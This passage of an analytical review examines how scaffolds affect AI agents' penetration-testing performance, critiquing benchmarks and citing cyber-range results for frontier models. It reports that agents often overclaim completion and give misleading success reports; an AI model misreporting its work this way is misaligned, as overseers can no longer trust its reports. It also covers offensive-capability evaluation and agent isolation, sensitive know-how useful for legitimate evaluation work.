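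No human checked the judgments about adaptation, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell and Harley, 2025) compared model judges of penetration tests with human experts, and the best model reached an F1 score of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement). In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for responding to break-ins, the scores of three model judges and a security expert had a correlation of 0.96. But the judges in both papers applied detailed rubrics, and *PentestJudge* broke its rubrics down into yes-or-no questions. Deciding whether a new command preserves an old assumption takes more interpretation.

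### Why the expert's plan helped only once

The judges also tagged the specific problems in each log, including some logs from additional models. In the first scenario, they tagged unsupported assumptions in 25 of 30 judgments when the model planned in advance, but in 5 of 30 when it followed the expert's plan. Tags for missing or unchecked prerequisites fell from 20 to 3. With the expert's plan, the most common problem was badly constructed commands, tagged in 18 of 30 judgments.

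The expert's plan seems to have removed most of the strategic mistakes, but it may not have made the agents better at adapting. The plan lists prerequisites in the right order, so an agent that obtains a missing one by moving to the next item might get credit for an adaptation that the expert had already thought of.

In the second scenario, the judges noted unsupported assumptions in 18 of 25 judgments even with the expert's plan, and missing prerequisites in 13. They cited unverified credentials, permissions on shared folders, and changes from one account to another. A plan can include reusing a recovered password without establishing which account it belongs to. In the logs, the agent repeatedly assumed that a credential for one account would also work for another, then changed tools when it didn't.

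The most likely explanation is therefore that the first plan specified most of what the agents would otherwise have got wrong, while the second left important facts for them to discover. No agent following the expert's plan in the second scenario reached the last three of the ten subtasks. Lohrasbi and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require adding the missing facts to the second plan and running it again.

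When the models planned the second scenario in advance, they mostly got stuck on the more basic step of installing a remote-control program on the next machine. They failed at this repeatedly, for example because a command still contained a placeholder. Fixing the command might have been enough there, without a change of strategy.

### The run that changed strategy

Lohrasbi and colleagues single out one run in the first scenario, in which Opus 4.5 followed a plan it had written in advance. After failing to extract credentials from the machine, the agent switched to trying likely passwords across several accounts and completed the objective.

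The agent both recovered and adapted meaningfully. It still needed a working credential but no longer depended on finding one stored on that machine. If all five judges credited this run and none of the other three, that split would account exactly for the 15 of 20.

The same model did much worse when it planned as it went. It collected credential material but never used it, and four of the five judges named recovery as the main obstacle. A model that can change strategy in one run may therefore fail to in another run, even in the same network.

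The judges knew how each run ended, so they may have rated the successful switch too favorably. Counting adaptations could also give an agent credit for leaving a viable route too soon, which *MazeRunner* classes as a failure.

### Different tasks, same two services

By a similar standard, the older version of PentestGPT in *Big Enough to Break Out* became fixated in all three of its stalled runs. In one, it spent about six rounds trying variations of the same idea for gaining administrator rights.

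The newer, autonomous version got stuck in a less obvious way. The researchers ran it three times on Enigma, a longer Hack The Box target, using Claude Opus 5. Each run created 56 to 59 tasks, nearly all of them for exploring or testing. Two of the final records contained no exploitation task, and the third contained four, none of which got the agent in. (One run had also selected an exploitation task that disappeared from the record when the target crashed.)

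The agent returned to the same two services 20 to 25 times per run, but a strict check for repeated exploration found none because no two tasks had the same objective. The agent had new evidence each time, so these were not simply reworded attempts. The planner kept splitting its investigation of the two services into smaller questions and hardly ever committed to an attack. Neither a rule against duplicate tasks nor better recall of old findings would have stopped this, because the planner wasn't repeating work it had forgotten.

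### Failures the agent does not notice

An agent can't repair a failure that it has recorded as a success. In the earlier formula, the recovery probability *r* can be split into two parts:

*r* = *d* × *c*

The probability that an agent recovers from a failure is *r* = *dc*, where *d* is the probability that it detects the failure and *c* is the probability that it recovers from a failure it has detected. If *d* is 0.60 and *c* is 0.80, then *r* is 0.48. Raising *c* to 1 would increase *r* only to 0.60, because the agent would still miss 40% of its failures. Raising *d* to 0.90 instead would increase *r* to 0.72.

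The formula is slightly too pessimistic because it counts every missed failure as permanent. A later step may expose the mistake, but by then the agent may be debugging the wrong step.

The validators that Lohrasbi and colleagues studied sometimes accepted weak evidence that a program was working, such as the creation of a file or process, or text that a command had merely printed. Some let the agent continue under an account whose identity nobody had verified. Bouchari and colleagues' evaluator could not have caught these errors, because it blocks actions before they run and the errors arise only once there is a result to interpret.

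In a separate assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the validators' explanations from 0 to 1. It gave them 0.92 for caution when they reported a failure but only 0.70 when they reported a success, which suggests that they accepted success too readily. However, the scores measure how well the validators explained their verdicts, not how often the verdicts were right, so they don't give a value for *d*.

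#### A weak criterion

Mamun and colleagues checked every verdict in their expert-plan runs by hand and found that the verdicts matched the intended criteria. A validator can apply a criterion correctly and still accept weak evidence, so this result need not contradict the later findings. For one task, the criterion was only that the agent had created a file, and whether the file worked became clear at the next task.

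A model that writes its own criteria may make them even easier to meet. The judges blamed the validator or the surrounding program for part of the trouble in 49 of 50 judgments when the model planned in advance, 33 of 40 when it planned as it went, and 42 of 55 when it followed the expert's plans. These counts include other faults in the program, such as not retrying after the model gave a malformed answer, so they don't isolate the effect of weak criteria.

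Using the same model as orchestrator and validator may add to the problem, since a wrong assumption about how accounts work will probably lead the model to misread the evidence in the same way. Agents may also have a more general tendency to report success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often left requested work unfinished and commonly gave misleading reports about it. The paper suggests that training may reward the appearance of completion, but it did not test this.

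One remedy is to check the machine instead of relying on a model's judgment. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes a verifier that looks for markers on each machine the agent is supposed to have captured. For tasks that require administrator access, the marker must be in a protected location, so ordinary access isn't enough. The benchmark uses this check to score agents, but a scaffold could do something similar during an attack by testing new access with a harmless action that works only if the access is real. This would raise *d* without changing the agent's ability to find another strategy.

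### Five added functions

Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, seem to offer a direct measurement of what better replanning is worth. They tested three agents, all on GPT-4, on 14 practice targets. Two were their own reconstructions of published systems, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, and the third was the original PentestGPT. They then reported how much each of five functions added to the share of subtasks completed:

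| | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory of earlier results | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Structured messages between components | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Checks on whether a tool is needed | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Adaptive planning | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Real-time monitoring | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| Total | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

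Adaptive planning lets an agent reorder its goals and change route after a partial failure. It has the largest gain in two of the three agents, but these are not separate measurements, so they are not good evidence for the value of recovery.

The totals make it hard to believe that the functions were tested one at a time, because there is no reason for the results of separate tests to add up to exactly 100%. Some failures could probably be fixed by either of two functions, and others by none. Even if each total were equally likely to fall anywhere between 95% and 105%, rounded to one decimal place, all three would come to exactly 100.0% only about once in a million times.

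#### What the appendix says

The appendix lists each function as a separate addition to the original agent. AutoAttacker, for instance, scores 25.9% in its original form and 53.0% with adaptive planning, a gain of 27.1 points. The appendix doesn't explain how these tests were done or give the number of runs. It also states that no model used added memory during the evaluation, apart from the document retrieval built into PenHeal. That statement may refer only to the original agents. If it also covers the modified ones, it contradicts the gains listed for shared memory.

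Huang and colleagues sorted failures by cause and matched each of the five functions to some of those causes. The totals would make sense if they had also divided each agent's remaining failures among the functions according to their apparent causes. The 27.1 would then be an estimate of how many subtasks failed for lack of adaptive planning, not the result of adding it. The identical gains for real-time monitoring fit this reading. All three agents failed every task that involved intercepting live traffic, so if those tasks made up 5% of the total, each agent would receive exactly 5 points for them.

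The appendix doesn't confirm this, so how the gains were measured remains unknown. They should not be treated as five separate effects.

The starting scores are also doubtful. For the three plain models, the overall score equals the average across seven task categories. The same calculation gives 46.3% for AutoAttacker, 68.6% for PentestGPT and 73.3% for PenHeal, all far above the baselines in the table. A different weighting of the categories might explain this, but the paper doesn't describe one. The original PenHeal's category average is also slightly higher than the 72.4% listed for PenHeal with adaptive planning.

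#### Planning and recovery under one label

Even if the reported gains are accurate, they don't show how much recovery contributed. Huang and colleagues treat planning, error detection and recovery as one capability, which they rate as low, moderate or high. PenHeal's score supposedly rose by 20.3 points after they added adaptive planning, even though its rating was high both before and after. PentestGPT's score supposedly rose by only 11.0 points, although its rating went from moderate to high.

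The original AutoAttacker often got stuck in a loop, repeating the same command or process, while the researchers recorded no such loops for the original PentestGPT or PenHeal. AutoAttacker also needed 49 human interventions across all the tasks, compared with 34 for PentestGPT and 5 for PenHeal. It completed every Active Directory task, but a person intervened 20 times and so did some of the recovery.

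## Do the gains survive stronger models?

Huang and colleagues ran all three of their agents on GPT-4, and most older scaffolds were built for models of roughly that strength. Those models had small context windows and often got commands wrong. If a scaffold mainly makes up for such weaknesses, it should help less with a model without them.

On several practice targets, the gains from elaborate scaffolds have largely disappeared. Recent models succeed with small scaffolds where earlier models needed a lot of help. But elaborate scaffolds still outperform simpler ones in some tests on the same model, and they can make an agent cheaper and more consistent.

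### Older scaffolds on newer models

Deng and colleagues argue that most older designs were workarounds. PentestGPT shortens tool output because early context windows were small. Teams of specialist agents divide the work because early models followed long instructions badly, and libraries of tool documentation fill gaps in a model's knowledge. Newer models need less help with all of these. But Deng and colleagues expect that planning over ten or more steps and judging whether a path is worth pursuing will stay difficult, because the difficulty comes from the task.

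They ran five older systems on several models. One of them, AutoPT, is a single agent whose program controls when it may move from one phase to the next. They later ran four of the five on newer models, leaving out Cochise because it specialises in Active Directory. The table gives the share of XBOW challenges solved and the number of machines fully compromised in the PentestGPT benchmark. The GPT-5.2 results use extended reasoning.

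| System | XBOW, GPT-4o | XBOW, GPT-5 | XBOW, GPT-5.2 | Machines (of 13), GPT-4o | Machines, GPT-5 | Machines, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 53% | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 50% | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 61% | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 56% | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Cochise | 34% | 43% | – | 4 | 4 | – |
| Plain shell | – | – | 54% | – | – | 8 |

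The five systems solved 27–39% of the XBOW challenges with GPT-4o and 40–49% with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues say the gap between the best and worst systems shrank by over half. They divide the gap by the lowest score, which gives 44% for GPT-4o and 22.5% for GPT-5, a drop of slightly less than half. In percentage points, the gap only fell from 12 to 9. The worst system failed 1.20 times as often as the best with GPT-4o and 1.18 times as often with GPT-5, so relative failure rates hardly changed.

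They also report that the gap on the 13 machines fell from two to one. This is true only without Cochise, which compromised four machines with every model. With Cochise included, the range widened from 4–6 machines to 4–8.

The convergence did not continue with GPT-5.2 either. The four remaining systems were within 11 points of each other on XBOW and within two machines on the other benchmark. Scores vary by two or three points between trials, so the change in the XBOW gap from 12 to 9 to 11 points may be noise.

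The improvement from better models is stronger evidence. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised each system's XBOW score by 6 to 15 points, while the best and worst scaffolds on GPT-4o were 12 points apart. A designer could therefore have gained about as much by waiting for the next model as by switching from the worst scaffold to the best.

The results from the plain shell, which has hardly any scaffold, are stronger evidence against the older designs. With GPT-5.2, the shell solved 54% of the XBOW challenges. PentestGPT and AutoPT solved fewer, by up to four percentage points, while VulnBot and PentestAgent solved more, by up to seven. On GOAD, the shell captured two servers, and none of the four older systems captured more with the same model.

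This fits the idea that the older designs were workarounds, but it doesn't show which parts became unnecessary, because Deng and colleagues compared whole systems. To find out, they would have needed to remove individual parts, such as PentestGPT's summaries, and measure the loss with both GPT-4o and GPT-5. The two systems that use teams of specialist agents also responded differently to the change of model. VulnBot gained only 6 points, as one would expect if its division of labour had mostly helped a weaker model, but PentestAgent gained 15.

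### Small scaffolds and coding agents

Cochise did much better when its own designers, Happe and Cito, tested it with 2026 models. They ran the 630-line version on GOAD five times with Gemini 3 Flash and five times with Claude Opus 4.7. Cochise took control of at least one of the three domains in every run, and of all three domains in three of the five runs with each model.

This goes further than PentestGPT v2, which captured four GOAD servers but not the one that controls the root domain of the larger forest. An agent that holds all three domains must also control that root domain. Opus 4.7 may have done better because it is newer than any model Deng and colleagues used. That explanation is less convincing for Gemini 3 Flash, because PentestGPT v2 captured only three servers with Gemini 3 Pro. But the two groups may have allowed different amounts of time and tokens, and PentestGPT v2 ran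 out of tokens on its last server.

Model choice affected speed and cost. Opus 4.7 compromised about 38 accounts an hour and Gemini 3 Flash about 16, but each account cost $0.74 with Opus and $0.11 with Gemini. The hourly rates varied by about half between runs.

Although Cochise is small, it still separates planning from execution, and both the planner and the executor check for invalid commands and repair them. Happe and Cito also tried mini-SWE-agent, a simpler coding agent, in pilot runs on GOAD. It broke in but did not go on to a multi-stage attack. They caution that they tested only one scaffold with one model at one time. Still, the result suggests that the amount of code is a poor guide to how much structure an agent needs.

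General-purpose coding agents are another simple alternative. Peng and colleagues gave two of them, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, a short prompt and ran them on the same DeepSeek model as the 13 specialised frameworks. The two agents scored 72 and 69 out of 130, and only four of the frameworks scored higher.

However, a coding agent with a short prompt is still more than a minimal scaffold, because products like Claude Code already manage long contexts, edit files and can start sub-agents. The results show that scaffolds designed for penetration testing often do worse than a good general scaffold, but not that scaffolds no longer matter.

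Specialised tools may also matter less than designers expected, at least for routine work, because models can write their own. When Peng and colleagues gave the CyberStrikeAI framework a smaller set of tools, it scored about as well as with the full set. When the frameworks lacked a suitable tool, they often wrote a Python program instead, though this worked less well on hard challenges.

In the study by Bouchari and colleagues, changing the model made much more difference than changing the scaffold. Their simplest agent solved 9 of 30 web challenges with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. Adding an evaluator and a planner left the number at 19.

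Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, also solved 19 of the 30 challenges, but it had only one attempt at each, while the other designs had three. The most elaborate design averaged fewer than 18 successes in a single pass through the challenges, so Claude Code did slightly better per pass. Because it used a different model, the comparison can't show that its scaffold was better. It cost more than twice as much per challenge, $1.26 compared with $0.59.

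Simple scaffolds may also do well because newer models have memorised public walkthroughs. If a model has memorised the route through a network such as GOAD, a planner or search procedure adds little, so tests on that network will understate how useful it would be in an unfamiliar one.

### Larger networks with and without help

Incalmo once seemed to be the clearest case of a model needing a scaffold, since Anthropic reported almost complete failure without it.

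Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on the Equifax replica without a specialized scaffold. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Anthropic post reporting that the model copied all the simulated personal data from the replica using only a Bash shell and standard open-source tools. Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 4.5 with the older Sonnet 3.5 adds that Sonnet 4.5 did this in some trials, while Sonnet 3.5 misdiagnosed the situation and gave up.

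Anthropic says the newer model immediately recognised a publicly known flaw and wrote working code to exploit it, without looking up the flaw or revising the code. This means a higher *p* in the earlier formula. It also removes one reason for using Incalmo, which chooses and runs exploits for the model. But the replica is not typical, since Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without the toolkit in only a minority of the networks.

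The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has since tested stronger models on networks of its own. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours by AISI's estimate. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed an average of 22 steps across all attempts, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with an average of 16.

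AISI does not name the scaffold in that post, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the one used in the original evaluation on the same network. It was a standard agent loop, in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result, with the usual penetration-testing tools and some additional ones. The agent also condensed its context to keep long runs going. So even this fairly plain loop used a form of summarising, which Deng and colleagues regard as a workaround for small context windows.

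In December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security controls and no route in deliberately left by its designers. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All three ran with their cyber safeguards off.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. It also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

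| Network | Scaffold | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten early MHBench networks | Incalmo | Six models | Full or partial success in 9 |
| Equifax replica | Bash shell with standard tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All the data in some trials |
| The Last Ones | Standard loop with extra tools in the original evaluation; not named for these models | Mythos Preview, April version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
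| | | Mythos Preview, later version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| | | GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Not named in AISI's abstract | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved |
| | | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run |

The Zero Energy result is strong evidence that the models improved, but not that a minimal scaffold is enough, because the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names the models and describes the network but doesn't describe the scaffold.

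Other tests also show large gains between the same model generations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of complete attacks that require planning, adaptation and recovery from failed steps. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category of a separate benchmark, which uses real software and hardware.

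The strongest models can now take over fairly complex practice networks without human help. On GOAD, a small planner and executor are enough for a recent model to take every domain in most runs. On the Equifax replica, a shell alone is sometimes enough. Long attacks in general therefore no longer require an elaborate scaffold, though one may still be necessary for weaker models or harder networks.

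### What a scaffold can still add

PentestGPT v2 is the main evidence that scaffolds can still help stronger models. With GPT-5.2, its success rate on the XBOW challenges was 24 percentage points higher than that of the best older system, both with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning increased the lead from 27 points to 31 with Opus 4.5 but reduced it from 30 points to 25 with Gemini 3 Pro, so it did not consistently make the scaffold less useful.

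Deng and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that their difficulty-aware planning provides something that better models cannot. They tested three models from about the same time, and the older systems kept their original tools, so part of their system's lead comes from better tooling. They also acknowledge that future models may solve problems they now consider hard. Cochise later succeeded on GOAD without a difficulty index, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

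MazeRunner, CheckMate and LuaN1aoAgent also did better than general coding agents on the same model, though the models are now old.

Some weaknesses also seem to persist as models improve. Peng and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 frameworks reported a false flag on at least one challenge, usually because the agent mistook similar-looking text for the real flag. Switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate these errors. A scaffold that checks the result independently could catch them with any model.

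#### When a benchmark gets too easy

A scaffold can also seem to lose its value because the benchmark has become too easy. Suppose that a scaffold halves the share of steps at which an agent fails for good. In the earlier model of independent steps, its effect on the success rate would be:

| Steps in the attack | Failures per step without the scaffold | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
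| 10 | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 61% |

The scaffold adds 25 points to the weaker model's success rate on a ten-step attack. It adds only 5 points to the stronger model's, even though it still prevents half of the failures. On a hundred-step attack, it adds about 24 points to the stronger model's success rate.

This can't explain why the older scaffolds converged slightly on XBOW, where none of them was near 100%, but it may apply to GOAD. Happe and Cito conclude that such targets leave little room for measuring further progress and recommend hardened networks, more stages and active defenders. Comparing scaffolds on Zero Energy could have the same problem with the two Astra models, which already succeed every time. Evaluators would have to compare time, cost or consistency instead, or find a harder network.

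#### Small models, cost and control

Many users can't or won't use the strongest models. Happe and Cito point out that privacy concerns and a wish to be independent of foreign suppliers lead organisations to use smaller models they can run themselves. Incalmo shows how much coded actions can help small models, since Haiku 3.5 with these actions outperformed the larger Sonnet 4 with a shell.

A scaffold can also be worth having if it only reduces cost or makes success more reliable, as the planner did in Bouchari and colleagues' tests. Deng and colleagues estimate that PentestGPT v2 is 1.8 times as cost-effective per success as the older systems on XBOW and 1.7 times on GOAD. On GOAD it made 18% more model calls but captured twice as many servers. Their cost comparison did not include the plain shell, so the saving over almost no scaffold is unknown.

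Scaffolds have uses even with a strong model. Happe and Cito run Cochise on a different computer from the one that sends commands to the target network, so the agent can't alter its own code, settings or logs. The logs label each model call by its purpose, which lets researchers work out how much of the budget went on replanning or on repairing failed commands. A scaffold can also block forbidden actions or ask a person to approve them. Isolating the agent and restricting its actions become more important as the agent becomes more capable.

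### What this means for evaluators

An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do has to avoid two opposite mistakes.

A poor scaffold can make a model look weaker than it is. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, Cochise compromised four machines with GPT-4o and four with GPT-5, while every other system improved with GPT-5. Someone who tested only with Cochise would have concluded that GPT-5 was no better at this task. On XBOW, GPT-5.2 solved 50% of the challenges with AutoPT and 85% with PentestGPT v2. A low score with one scaffold is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, particularly if an attacker could easily use a better scaffold.

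The token budget can have a similar effect. On The Last Ones, AISI found that models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and it expects Mythos Preview would have got further with more tokens. An evaluation that stops earlier may underestimate the model even with a good scaffold.

The opposite mistake is to credit the model with expertise that people wrote into the scaffold. Haiku 3.5 copied all the data from the Equifax replica using Incalmo. This result shows what someone with both the model and the scaffold could do, which matters for judging risk if that system is available, but it doesn't show that Haiku 3.5 could plan and carry out the attack by itself.

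Testing each model with both a minimal scaffold and the best elaborate one would address both problems, provided the two scaffolds get the same budget and starting access. The result with the minimal scaffold shows roughly what the model can do without much help, and the difference between the two results shows how much the elaborate scaffold adds for that model. Evaluators should choose and tune the elaborate scaffold on separate targets, because picking the one that scores best on the test itself would exaggerate its benefit.

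The comparison also needs repeating when the model changes, even if its name stays the same. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, an improvement at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. But the later version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. An evaluator who had changed the scaffold at the same time might have credited the scaffold with the model's improvement.
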